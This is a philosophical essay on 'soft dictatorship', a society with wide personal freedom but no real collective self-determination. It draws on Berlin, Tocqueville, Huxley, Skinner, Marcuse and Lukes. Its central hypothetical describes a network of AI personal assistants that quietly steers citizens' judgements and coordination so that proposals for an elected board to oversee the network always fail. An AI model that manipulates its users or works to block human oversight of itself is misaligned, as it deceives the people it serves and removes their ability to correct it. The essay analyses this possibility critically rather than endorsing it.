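# Personal Freedom Without Collective Self-Determination Under Advanced Manipulation

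## What the scenario claims and the terms it needs

Soft dictatorship is a possible kind of society in which people have wide personal freedom, and feel free, but cannot change how their society works. Someone or something steers their judgements about public matters, obstructs their attempts to act together, or has power over the institutions that should answer to them, with little use of police or prisons. Political theorists have long argued over parts of this idea, mostly in debates about liberty. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently joined those debates because software now selects much of what people read and can influence what they believe.

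The scenario is set in a country of thirty million people, some generations from now. Its citizens choose their own work and leave it when it bores them. They marry whom they like or stay single. They practice religion or mock it, watch what they please, and travel abroad and return. Elections take place every four years, with several parties and an honest count. Nobody goes to prison for an opinion. Most people sincerely tell pollsters that they are free.

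Almost everyone in this country also relies on a personal assistant, a program that chooses their news, drafts their letters and gives them advice, and a single network runs all the assistants. Now and then people come to think that an elected board should supervise the network, but the idea always fails. In one decade most people find it dull. In another it is popular, but its supporters hardly know of one another and each thinks he is a crank. Once, parliament passes a law, and the agency in charge reads it so narrowly that nothing changes. Each failure has an ordinary explanation. Meanwhile the public gets its way on school hours, parks and pensions, where the network has no stake. Over a century, no public wish that the steering power opposes becomes policy.

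If people mostly want what the steering power wants, policy will match their wishes year after year. The scenario claims that they still cannot change course, because policy would have stayed the same if they had wanted something else.

"Soft dictatorship" is a descriptive label with no agreed single source. The closest term is "soft despotism", which is usually associated with Tocqueville. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog applies that term to global AI systems and asks whether it matters if the boot is biological or artificial. The word "dictatorship" is slightly misleading because it suggests a dictator, and there need not be one. The steering power could be a ruler, a firm or an AI system. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence, describes the head of a state's AI training programme seizing power with a system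 that can defeat any opposition. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that technology companies already influence both private behaviour and elections without having to answer for it, even though the same technology may bring people more leisure and better entertainment. The essay *All Watched Over* describes an "AI benevolent dictator" that looks after people as parents look after children.

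The steering power could also belong to no one in particular. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that societies create, largely without intending to, structures that shape their members' beliefs and desires. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation, fits this description, at least while people are still handing over power voluntarily. If nobody steers, saying that the steering power "opposes" a wish can only mean that the arrangement regularly defeats it.

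### Personal freedom and collective self-determination

In the scenario, personal freedom is a person's ability to run their own life (work, movement, belief, speech, relationships) without other people stopping them. Collective self-determination is a people's ability to form judgements about common affairs, act on them together, see them take effect and revise them. Lazar describes it as a process in which people make themselves less subject to social structures that poorly reflect their values. He holds that formal equality is not enough, and that members need "positive political power to shape the shared terms of our social existence".

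That says what the thing is for, but it is hard to hold a society up against it and see what is missing. Four working conditions make this easier:

- Judgement: members form political judgements that answer to reasons.
- Coordination: members can learn each other's judgements and act together.
- Decision: a procedure turns judgements into decisions, and no outsider fixes the result.
- Control: institutions carry the decisions out, and the people can reverse them.

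A judgement answers to reasons if good evidence or a good argument against it would tend to change it, and if it does not shift merely because someone has found an effective psychological trigger. Such a judgement may still be wrong or poorly informed. Many voters have always held poorly informed opinions, and that alone does not put them under someone else's control.

Coordination is separate from good reasoning because people can reach sound conclusions without knowing that others share them. In the imagined country, coordination failed during the decade when each supporter of the board thought he was a crank. The decision condition requires more than an honest count. If someone else decides which proposals reach the ballot, voters choose only within limits they did not set.

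Control consists of execution and reversal. Lazar holds that power is legitimate only if those subject to it can challenge decisions and ultimately replace the people who make them. He adds a requirement of publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. He argues by comparison with consent, which is doubtful when the person giving it does not know what she is agreeing to, and which stays current only if she can withdraw it. In his example, a town appoints a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. None of them can back up a claim to office, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority. A steering power that citizens do not know about has an even weaker claim to authority than the constables, since nobody tried to appoint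 it and citizens cannot withdraw an authorisation they never gave.

A steering power needs to break only one of the four conditions, and it can break a different one each time. This makes the scenario less far-fetched than total mind control, but also harder to tell apart from ordinary politics. No existing democracy fully meets the conditions, and people can lose votes repeatedly even when all four hold. The imagined country differs in that the wishes in question keep failing, whichever route people use to pursue them.

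### Negative and positive liberty

Most of this debate uses terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which separates two questions that people tend to treat as one. The first is how much a person or group can do without interference from others, and the answer measures their negative liberty. The second is who or what determines that someone does one thing rather than another. People have positive liberty when they determine this themselves.

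Only other people can take away negative liberty. A man who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not unfree, because nobody is preventing him. Berlin ties coercion to deliberate interference, but a few lines later he counts people as oppressors whether or not they intend to frustrate anyone's wishes. His account may therefore still cover an arrangement that no one designed, provided that people keep it going.

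The two questions can have different answers. Berlin allowed that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects largely alone. In the imagined country, people are free from interference in much of their lives but don't control their common affairs.

Positive liberty can belong to a person or to a people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives Rousseau as perhaps the clearest case of the collective version, in which the individual becomes free by taking part in a community's control over its own affairs. Berlin worried that such ideas could lead to coercion. He described a progression that begins with the harmless thought that I can be a slave to my passions as well as to a master. People then divide the self into a higher, rational part and a lower one, and identify the higher self with some larger whole, such as a nation or a class. Finally,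 rulers claim to know what the real self wants and coerce the actual person in its name.

Anyone who tells the contented citizens of a soft dictatorship that they do not really want what they say they want is near the top of that slope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to avoid it, proposed by the philosopher John Christman. On his account, positive liberty depends on how a person came to have a desire, not on what the desire is for. A woman who adopts a strict religious life is positively free if she weighed it against real alternatives that she knew of, and unfree if others produced the desire through indoctrination or deceit. Similarly, the judgement condition depends on how the citizens lost interest in an elected board, not on whether they ought to want one. A drawback of this approach is that a state trying to improve how people form their desires may well intrude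 on their negative liberty.

A formula from the legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum also removes some of the apparent paradox. He argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom relates an agent, a constraint, and something the agent might do or become. One claim about the imagined country is that each citizen is free from other people's interference to live as she likes. Another is that steering leaves the citizens together unfree to change how the network operates. The two claims differ in agent, constraint and purpose, so they do not contradict each other. This does not establish that both could be true of the same thirty million people.

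### Felt, available and exercised freedom

In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguished two concepts of freedom. On an opportunity-concept, being free depends on what options are open to us, whether or not we use them. On an exercise-concept, a person is free only to the extent that she has actually determined herself and the shape of her life. Negative theories of freedom usually rely on an opportunity-concept, which Taylor thought was inadequate on its own.

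Askland's *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom* reconstructs Taylor's reasoning. People have desires about their desires. Someone may regard a fear that drives him as an obstacle he could lose without losing any part of who he is. When he acts from that fear, he does what he wants in a sense, but he is not free. If we sometimes recognize such desires in ourselves, there may be others we fail to recognize. The individual therefore cannot be the final authority on whether he is free. Taylor was writing about fear, false consciousness and borrowed standards, but a skilled manipulator would try to produce desires that their owner does not suspect.

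Askland objects that Taylor absorbs political freedom into personal freedom. The problems with the right to vote, for example, seem to be tangible ones, such as fraudulent counts or a lack of viable candidates, but Taylor's approach would require an endless study of every way in which voters might deceive themselves. The objection is half right. Personal and political freedom must stay distinct, or soft dictatorship is a contradiction in terms. But the imagined country has honest counts and many candidates, so it passes all of Askland's tangible tests. If anything is wrong with its elections, some of the fault may lie in how the voters reached their judgements, and a theory of political freedom that leaves this out will miss that fault.

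Taylor's contrast leaves out how free a person feels. Felt freedom is a person's sense of being free, as they report it. Available freedom consists of the options actually open to them. Exercised freedom is freedom used to make choices that shape what happens. It is somewhat broader than Taylor's notion because it covers what people do with others as well as what they make of their own lives.

The three can occur separately. Berlin wrote that he felt free to the degree that he believed himself to be a thinking, willing being who answers for his own choices. Someone who held that belief falsely would feel just as free. There is also the old problem of the contented slave. If freedom meant only that nothing frustrates a person's desires, she could become free by wanting less, and a slave who wanted only what her master permits would be perfectly free. Theorists of negative liberty avoid this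 result by counting what a person might want to do as well as what she does want.

On election day, a citizen of the imagined country feels free in the voting booth and can choose any party on the ballot. Whether she and her fellow voters exercise freedom depends on whether voting differently would have changed the outcome, and it would not have on questions where the steering power has a stake. She seems freer in her private life. When she gives up nursing to build boats, her choice shapes what happens, because she becomes a boatbuilder. The choice counts as fully hers unless her assistant influenced it.

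### Manipulation, coercion and persuasion

The two broad ways to influence someone's decision are to change the options and to change how the person sees them. A coercer removes every acceptable option but one. The victim usually knows what is going on and can explain afterwards why she gave in. A rational persuader offers reasons or incentives that the other person can inspect and turn down. A manipulator interferes with how the person makes the decision.

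*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Hiddenness is central to this definition, which does not require falsehood. For example, people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, so an assistant could weaken its user's interest in an elected board by telling a true story about a corrupt board elsewhere each time the subject comes up.

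The philosopher Robert Noggle offers a rival definition of manipulation that does not require it to be hidden. On his view, beliefs ought to be true, desires ought to aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions ought to fit the situation. To manipulate a person is to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals, which can be done openly. His example is Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness, where the tempter's aim is obvious. Defenders of hiddenness reply that a person who sees a temptation can weigh it like anything else. They count the case as coercion if she cannot resist, and as being moved by bad reasons if she can resist but does not. They also offer a counter-example. Suppose that friends secretly arrange for a drinker to come across accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and she stays sober, as she herself thinks she should. Her beliefs and desires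 are as they ought to be, but she would still feel manipulated if she found out.

Neither side has a conclusive argument, and the choice between them affects the scenario. If manipulation must be hidden, exposure ends it, and a steered people could recover its judgement by learning the truth. If it can work in the open, citizens may know that the network steers them and still be steered. It is safer to use a definition that covers both cases, on which manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement, often without their noticing. Bribing the head of the agency that supervises the network would not count, because the bribe bypasses nobody's judgement, though a soft dictatorship can still use bribery.

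Influence that counts as manipulation still counts when the manipulator means well. Berlin thought that a reformer treats people as objects without wills of their own when he pushes them towards goals that only he sees, even if he makes them happier. Berlin used "manipulate" more loosely than this report does, since he spoke of rulers manipulating choices through threats and rewards.

### The scenario among bad futures

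Soft dictatorship might be an example of what Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord treats this as a form of existential catastrophe, which he describes as the loss of humanity's potential. The other two forms are extinction and a collapse of civilisation without recovery.

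Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, and an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives an example of each kind. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. In a toy case by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks the rules. All the citizens hate this system, but they cannot coordinate to stop it. In an enforced dystopia, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. A desired dystopia is one that most people want. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, human beings hand everything over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, and a brilliant civilisation carries on with nobody in it whose welfare matters.

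Ord's division sorts societies by what their people want and takes those wants as given. Most people in the imagined country are content, so it would count as a desired dystopia, if it is a dystopia at all. That classification is misleading because in a soft dictatorship the arrangement itself may produce people's wants. If a ruler or a firm produces them for its own ends, the society resembles an enforced dystopia, except that it doesn't need physical force. If nobody is in control and the citizens merely fail to find one another, it is closer to Alexander's case, though with far milder suffering.

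The scenario may also fall outside the category. Ord's definition requires permanence and the loss of nearly all value, and the scenario guarantees neither. Citizens who lack control cannot easily vote their way out, which suggests lock-in, but a foreign shock or a quarrel among the rulers could still end the arrangement. Whether nearly all value is lost depends on one's moral theory, as the EA Forum entry notes. A classical utilitarian could apply the term "dystopia" even to a world in which everyone lives like the luckiest citizens of today's rich countries, if that world ruled out something vastly better.

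### The puzzle

If manipulation is strong enough to take collective choice away, how can it leave individuals free?

People use the same faculty of judgement in politics and in private life. A power that can keep thirty million people from wanting an elected board for decades could presumably also influence whom they marry and what they believe about God. If it does, they are personally free only in the sense that their options remain open and they feel content, and the society is a thorough dictatorship, even if it treats them gently. If the manipulation is too weak for that, it is not obvious why the power would always prevail on public questions.

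There are three possible ways around this problem. First, a light influence on each citizen may be enough. Lazar points out that modest influence over each person can add up to great power when one party exercises it over everybody. A platform's decision to promote or bury a single post hardly matters to the post's author, but the platform's policy on amplification can be decisive for public debate. Second, the steering power may leave judgement alone and work on coordination or institutions, in which case individuals could keep even their positive liberty in private matters. Third, "personal freedom" in the scenario may mean only negative liberty. Some liberals would accept that, since they refuse on principle to look behind a person's choices, which they consider disrespectful. The scenario is then coherent, but its citizens have less freedom than they think, in their own lives as well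 as in politics.

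## Earlier accounts of contented subjection

The idea that one person can control another without being noticed is much older than software. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, Jean-Jacques Rousseau advised a tutor to let the pupil believe he is the master while the tutor really is. "There is no subjection so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of liberty", he wrote, because it captures the will itself. The tutor arranges the pupil's work, play, pleasures and pains. The pupil does only what he wants, but he ought to want only what the tutor wants him to do.

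Rousseau gives an example from a few weeks he spent in charge of a spoiled boy. The boy wanted a walk, Rousseau pretended to be busy, and the boy threatened to go out alone. Rousseau wished him a pleasant journey. The footman, as instructed, refused to go with him. In the street, people made mocking remarks that Rousseau had arranged, and a friend followed at a distance to keep the boy safe. After that, the boy no longer threatened to go out without Rousseau, though nobody had forbidden it.

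An order shows a child that someone else's will opposes his own, so he bargains, evades and looks for the tutor's weak points. If the tutor secretly arranges what happens in the street instead, the child sees nothing to resist. Rousseau also thought that hidden control was better for the mind, because a child who is told when to eat and walk stops thinking about either, while a child who meets only circumstances has to reason about them. The pupil does not know who arranged those circumstances. Rousseau did not count this as a loss, since the pupil was a child and would grow up. But on the last page of the book the adult Emile, about to become a father, asks his tutor to keep governing him.

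### Tocqueville's mild despotism

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville asked what sort of oppression democratic nations had to fear. He wrote that the Roman emperors' tyranny was violent but limited, since they could take a man's property or his life, but most provinces ran their own affairs and the details of private life were beyond the emperors' reach. A democratic despotism would be mild, but it would reach everybody and "degrade men without tormenting them". Tocqueville compared it to a parent's power, except that a parent prepares children for adulthood and this power tries to keep adults in "perpetual childhood". He could not find a name for it, because "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit.

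The process begins when equality dissolves the ties of rank that, in an aristocracy, bind each man to others who will help him. People then withdraw to their children and friends, living near their fellow citizens without noticing them. Isolated people are too weak to manage common business, so the state takes it over. It provides for their security, foresees their needs, directs their industry and regulates how they inherit. Each service gives them one less occasion to use their own judgement. The state then covers society with small, uniform rules that seldom compel action but constantly prevent it. People end up timid and industrious, and the government directs them as a shepherd directs a flock.

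People put up with this partly because it is comfortable and partly because they vote for it. Tocqueville thought that his contemporaries wanted both to be led and to remain free, and that elections let them have both. They console themselves that "they have chosen their own guardians". In his view, each man accepts being controlled because the people at large control him, rather than a particular person or class.

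Tocqueville did think that elections made a difference. An elected sovereign may oppress people more than an unelected one but degrades them less, since each man can imagine that he is obeying himself. But voting every few years does not keep up the habit of self-government, and people who have lost that habit will choose badly. He found it strange that governments thought citizens unfit to run small matters, where common sense is enough, yet trusted them with the fate of the whole country.

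Tocqueville's account differs from soft dictatorship in two ways. One is that his subjects lose their freedom in small things. He wrote that he would consider freedom less necessary in great matters than in little ones, if the two could be separated, because daily subjection in minor affairs breaks the will. In the imagined country of thirty million, people are free in their daily lives but powerless on the great questions. His mechanism could still operate there, but only if personal assistants replaced his petty rules by making so many small decisions for people that they lost the habit of deciding.

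The other difference is that Tocqueville didn't expect the arrangement to last. He called a constitution that is republican at the head and ultra-monarchical in all its other parts "a short-lived monster". He thought bad rulers and an inept public would soon ruin it, and the nation would then either build freer institutions or submit to a single master. His account is therefore useful for understanding what soft dictatorship would be like, but it gives little support to the claim that it could survive for a century.

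His remedies, in the next chapter, were substitutes for the independent powers that nobles used to have. He did not want to bring back the nobility, and he thought it "necessary and desirable" for a democratic government to be active and powerful. Bodies of private citizens could take over part of the administration, and elected local officials would not depend on the central government for their posts. Political, commercial, scientific and literary associations would be too strong for the state to oppress quietly. Courts have to hear even the humblest person's complaint, and legal formalities slow down the strong. He relied most on the press, which lets an isolated person appeal to the whole nation, and he believed that servitude could not be complete while the press was free.

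That last belief is hard to apply to a country where anyone may publish but a single network selects what each person reads. Most of Tocqueville's remedies work by putting isolated people in touch with one another or with someone who must listen. They are much less effective if the steering power controls how people get in touch.

### The dispute over who holds the power

Readers disagree about what Tocqueville was warning against. The website Libertarianism.org, which reprints the chapter as *What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear*, presents it as a warning about a "nurturing government". The economist Friedrich Hayek invoked Tocqueville against a kind of egalitarianism he thought would leave people dependent on the state, and the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb used him to support the welfare reforms of the 1990s. On the left, the political theorist Sheldon Wolin read him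 as showing how the market and the state together pacify a people.

*Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination* (Halikias, 2025) reviews these readings and argues for another, in which equality itself produces subjection without a master. An aristocrat's servant knew whom he served, but a democratic servant signs a contract as his employer's equal, and servant and employer then both describe command as an exchange between equals. The factory worker depends on the class of masters but on no master in particular. Public opinion subjects people in a similar way. Someone who refuses to defer to any individual's judgement has almost unlimited confidence in the public's, and Tocqueville wrote that the majority "does not need to constrain him; it convinces him."

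The libertarian reading has support in Tocqueville's text, since the shepherd in the famous passage is the government. But it omits his remark that democratic government should be strong, and it barely covers factories or public opinion. Halikias covers more of what Tocqueville wrote. His reading is also more relevant to soft dictatorship, because it describes people who seek out and oppose every visible superior and for that reason do not recognise impersonal power. He admits that Tocqueville sometimes romanticised the Middle Ages, and that an impersonal state and market may still be better than the small-scale personal rule they replaced.

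### *Brave New World*

In *Brave New World*, the English novelist Aldous Huxley (1932) put identifiable people in charge. Ten World Controllers govern a planet where technicians grow babies in bottles, prepare them for one of five castes and teach them slogans in their sleep. Adults have secure jobs, casual sex and soma, a drug with few unpleasant after-effects. When a discontented colleague asks a young woman named Lenina whether she wishes she were free, she answers that she is already free to have a wonderful time.

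Part of the method is to keep feelings shallow. Mustapha Mond, one of Huxley's Controllers, explains this to students who have never known family, monogamy or romance. He compares strong emotion to water under pressure in a pipe. Through one hole, the water comes out in a great jet, and through twenty, it comes out in twenty feeble fountains. People with no passionate attachments have less reason to defy the state on anyone's behalf. The novel's citizens also lack serious art, religion and free scientific inquiry, which Mond considers a sacrifice necessary for stability.

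In his foreword to the 1946 edition of *Brave New World*, Huxley treated the story as a forecast. Government by clubs and firing squads is inefficient, he argued, and a really efficient totalitarian state would rule people who need no coercion "because they love their servitude". The rulers would first have to provide economic security. They would then need better techniques of suggestion, such as infant conditioning and drugs, and a science of human differences that assigns everyone to a suitable place, since misfits have dangerous thoughts and spread them. They would also need a harmless substitute for alcohol and, after some generations, a system of eugenics. Propaganda would work largely by never mentioning certain subjects.

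One remark in the foreword comes very close to describing soft dictatorship. Huxley wrote that sexual freedom tends to grow in compensation as political and economic freedom shrinks, and that a dictator would do well to encourage it. His only evidence was little more than the number of divorces in some American cities. His other forecasts are also a reason to treat the remark with caution. He thought all the world's governments would probably be more or less totalitarian before anyone harnessed atomic energy, but they were not. He also thought only a popular movement towards decentralisation and self-help could stop the trend, and he saw no sign of one.

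The novel is a worse match than the foreword because its citizens feel free but have little personal freedom. The hatchery chooses their work before they are born, and the Controllers send people who think for themselves to remote islands.

### *Walden Two*

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner described a similar arrangement, and approved of it, in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). Most of the book is conversation between Frazier, who founded a rural community of about a thousand people, and two visiting professors, the psychologist Burris, who narrates, and the philosopher Castle. The SF Encyclopedia treats Burris as Skinner's stand-in, while the magazine Time called Frazier Skinner's alter ego. Both readings have some merit, since Skinner spends much of the book arguing with himself.

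The community completes children's ethical training by age six. In one exercise, they come home from a long walk, tired and hungry, and must stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first they may joke or sing, but later they must wait in silence. Later still, a coin toss decides which half eats first while the rest stand for another five minutes. Any resentment the losers feel is directed at luck rather than at the children who are eating. The aim is self-control, but Frazier concedes that "the control always rests in the last analysis in the hands of society".

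In practice "society" means six Planners whom the members do not elect. Castle remarks that the members have no voice, and Frazier replies that they do not want one. A member who dislikes a rule may argue against it to the Managers and appeal to the Planners, but he may not discuss it with other members. He remains free to think the rule is mistaken, but the ban on discussion stops him from finding out who agrees.

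Frazier claims that people under this kind of control "nevertheless feel free". They do what they want, but the community has designed their wants. Skinner made the same point in his own voice in a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* (2020). He wrote that a person feels free when doing the things he wants to do, then asked, "But why does he want to do them?" In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he cited Rousseau and Tocqueville as writers who had noticed that gentle control is still control. He argued that even a teacher who only selects the reading has controlled the student to some degree. Skinner concluded that nobody escapes such influences, so we can only choose between designing them well and leaving them to chance.

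Castle calls the training "sadistic tyranny" and says that children standing in front of forbidden soup do not sound happy or free. When Frazier explains that nobody in the community enjoys triumphing over anyone else, Castle answers that Frazier has taken the mainspring out of the watch. Frazier replies that this is an experimental question and that Castle has the wrong answer. But Burris privately doubts that Frazier could have tested most of his methods in only ten years, and thinks he is working on faith.

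When Frazier is later accused of despotism, he responds, according to the study guide SparkNotes, by leading his visitors among the members so that they can see for themselves. This is a weak reply, because it shows at most that the members are content, as they would be under a successful despot of this sort. His criticism of democracy is stronger. In a scene that Education Week (1990) reprinted as *Walden Two*, he says that democracy is the will of the majority, not of the people, and that his heart goes out to "the everlasting minority". A group that loses every vote does have little control over common affairs, but Frazier's solution extends that lack of control to everybody except the Planners. Castle eventually decides that the place is fascist. Frazier admits to Burris that the whole project grew out of his wish to control people and, in the SparkNotes summary, that the only effective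 way he found to do so was to give them what they want.

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's later claims in an essay on chomsky.info (1971). He wrote that Skinner gave no evidence for his claims about what science had discovered about control, and that these claims were trivial or incoherent when examined. Even if Skinner was right that influence is everywhere, it doesn't follow that all influence is alike. A student can read the syllabus, complain about it to her classmates and campaign to change it. The members of Walden Two gave up the freedom to campaign for change when they accepted a rule against discussing the community's code.

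### Comfortable unfreedom without a planner

Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had emigrated to the United States, thought that rich societies had reached a similar condition without anyone like Frazier. *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) opens with the claim that "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" prevails in advanced industrial civilisation. In his view, the whole system of production and the interests that profit from it steer people. People come to need the goods the system delivers, and so to need the system itself. They work long hours to buy cars and hi-fi sets in which they recognise themselves.

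Marcuse called many of these needs false, meaning that particular social interests impose them on people and that they perpetuate toil, aggression, misery and injustice, even when satisfying them is pleasant. He counted most needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest among them, and held that only vital needs such as food, clothing and housing have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. Like Huxley, he thought that looser sexual morals could tie people more firmly to the existing order. He also denied that free elections were enough to make people free, since slaves who elect their masters still have masters. He thought people lacked both the ability to imagine a society organised differently and the free time that modern technology could already give them.

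This theory is hard to disprove, because complaints can be taken as evidence that the system is oppressive and their absence as evidence that it has absorbed people. Marcuse partly avoided this problem by admitting that he wavered between two hypotheses: that advanced society could contain any fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that forces existed which might break through. The student revolts of the late 1960s, in some of the world's richest countries, showed that absorption was less complete than the book's more pessimistic passages suggest.

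In *Democracy Incorporated* (2008), Wolin went further than his reading of Tocqueville and described what he called inverted totalitarianism. The Nazi regime kept its population mobilised, subordinated business to politics and depended on its leader. In the inverted form, which Wolin saw developing in the United States, the population is politically passive, business dominates politics, and the system produces leaders and does not depend on any particular one. Corporations and the state govern in partnership. They rely on lobbying, campaign money, concentrated media and constant polling, and on job insecurity, which leaves people little energy for public affairs. The constitution stays in force and elections continue.

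The citizens Wolin describes are less happy than Tocqueville's. They fail to object because they are busy, anxious and divided, and have lost the experience of acting together as citizens. The word "totalitarianism" is too strong for a country with opposition parties and independent courts, though Wolin was describing a tendency rather than a finished state. His account is still useful because it shows that a people can lose control of its common affairs without being made content.

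### Power over what people want

The British political theorist Steven Lukes tried to make such suspicions something researchers could study. *Power: A Radical View* (1974) distinguishes three dimensions of power. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl had studied who won open conflicts. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision, close to what is now called agenda control. Both views assume that the losers have grievances, even if nobody hears them. Lukes added that the most effective use of power may be to shape people's perceptions and preferences so that they never form grievances.

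For a decade, most people in the imagined country found the elected board dull. An observer studying the country during that decade would see no conflict over the board and so, using Dahl's method, would find no exercise of power. Lukes's third dimension of power does not require visible conflict, so it covers that decade.

Lukes's main example comes from a study of air pollution by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. East Chicago and Gary are neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations, and both had very dirty air. East Chicago acted against it in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary acted later because it depended on one company, U.S. Steel, whose reputation for power kept the issue quiet without the company having to say much. Lukes argued that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal, so the silence in Gary did not show that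 its residents were satisfied.

The comparison is good evidence that something suppressed the issue, but weaker evidence about what residents wanted. Gary's residents may have wanted clean air all along and kept quiet because they feared for their jobs or thought protest hopeless. In that case the example belongs to the second dimension.

### Who may call a want false?

Most of these accounts depend on someone outside the contented population who can see that its contentment is misplaced. Huxley's narrator and Marcuse both take that position. It is awkward to defend, since the critic grew up in the same society and saw the same advertisements.

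Marcuse wrote that no tribunal could justly claim the right to decide which needs people should develop. Individuals must say for themselves which of their needs are true, but only "in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. Until then, their answers do not settle the question, and the critic's view stands in for theirs. Marcuse discussed the old idea of an educational dictatorship, which would force people to be free in the sense of Rousseau's general will, and asked who would educate the educators. A year later, in *Repressive Tolerance*, he nevertheless proposed withdrawing toleration from movements of the right. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had acquired the right to tell other people what their true needs were, and how he had escaped the indoctrination that affected everyone else.

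Lukes gave a more careful answer in 1974, suggesting that a person's real interests are what she would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, and above all independently of the power in question. Because this is a claim about what people would choose, there can be evidence for it. Researchers can observe what people do when control weakens, or compare places that differ mainly in who holds power, as Crenson did. Lukes pointed to low-caste Indians who converted to other religions when they had the chance, which suggests that they had never fully accepted their rank within Hinduism.

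The political scientist Colin Hay objected that the analyst still ends up judging which preferences are authentic, and so looks down on people he considers deluded. The sociologist Ted Benton described a paradox of emancipation, in which someone who frees people against their will imposes his own wishes on them, just as he accuses their rulers of doing. James Scott, who had studied Malaysian peasants, argued that subordinate people are often not deceived. They tell the powerful what they want to hear and mock them in private, and an outsider mistakes their public deference for consent.

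In the second edition of his book (2005), Lukes gave up part of his position. He accepted that "real interests" can mean different things for different explanatory purposes, and that power need not harm the person subject to it. He still held that some people adapt their desires to what their situation allows ("adaptive preferences"), and that the powerful can cause this.

The critic can avoid much of the paternalism by taking John Christman's approach, described earlier, and asking how a want arose rather than whether it is a good one. But the critic then needs evidence of that process, which a comparison between two cities supplies only indirectly. The approach also gives up Marcuse's objection to some wants, such as those of the many people who know that advertisers are working on them, think it over and buy the car.

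### Rulers and cooperation

Rousseau's tutor, Huxley's Controllers and Skinner's Planners all know what they are doing. Tocqueville describes a government whose power grows out of many requests for help rather than a plot. Marcuse and Wolin identify groups that benefit from the arrangement without claiming that any of them designed it. U.S. Steel falls in between, since it benefited from the silence in Gary but seems to have done little to bring it about. A ruler's interests would explain why the public gets its way on parks but loses on the one question that threatens him. Without a ruler, something else has to account for that pattern, and neither Marcuse nor Wolin shows that a system would be so selective. The accounts without a ruler have the advantage of needing no secret or exceptional skill, and of describing an arrangement that nobody can end by removing one person.

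These accounts also differ in what they require of the subjects. Huxley's forecast requires people to love their servitude, and Frazier needs members who have learned from infancy to want what the community wants. Tocqueville's citizens take a more active part, because they vote for their guardians and ask them for more. Marcuse's consumers only have to keep working and buying. Wolin's citizens may dislike their rulers intensely as long as they stay at home, and the residents of Gary may have hated the smoke. Keeping people from acting together on a few subjects is a much smaller task than making a whole people love its condition, which Huxley thought would take a research effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project.

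## Whether a person can be free in a people that does not govern itself

A steering power that needs to defeat only a few public wishes can leave most of private life alone. Some theorists of freedom think a person can be entirely free under a government in which she has no part. Others think her freedom would be at risk, or that she would have only permission to live as she likes.

### A despot who leaves people alone

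Berlin argued that personal freedom is separate from self-government because how far a government interferes with people is a different question from who controls it. A despot could decide to interfere very little, so people could have a great deal of negative liberty without governing themselves. Berlin wrote that such a despot might be unjust, or care little for virtue or knowledge, and still meet John Stuart Mill's standard if he curbed his subjects' liberty less than many other regimes do. Berlin was making a logical point, and he accepted that self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better than the alternatives. In a 1962 television interview, he said he saw no way to reconcile the liberal idea of freedom with the idea of freedom as self-government.

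The argument is valid, but its despot leaves people's minds alone, while the network in the imagined country manipulates them. Whether manipulation takes away negative liberty depends on what counts as interference. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only prevention. On their view, a citizen whose assistant has put her off the elected board is still free to support it, because nothing stops her. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit also counts deceiving people and manipulating how they understand their options, and he thinks Berlin broadly agrees with him. If he is right about Berlin, the network resembles the liberal-minded despot only while it keeps its manipulation out of private life.

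### From one resident to a whole people

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek distinguished individual liberty, the absence of coercion by others, from political liberty, a share in choosing the government, making laws and controlling the administration. When he wrote, residents of Washington, D.C., resident aliens and the young had no vote in national elections, yet Hayek thought it obvious that they could enjoy full individual liberty. He also thought that people could have political liberty and lose individual liberty, since millions had voted themselves into dependence on a tyrant. In his view these are different goods that share a name, so someone who trades one for the other does not end up with more or less freedom overall.

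Hayek's examples show that one person can be free without a share in political power, but not that everyone can be free when nobody has a share, which is what the scenario requires. A resident of Washington lived under laws that voters elsewhere had made for themselves as well as for her, and officials who mistreated her had to answer to those voters' representatives.

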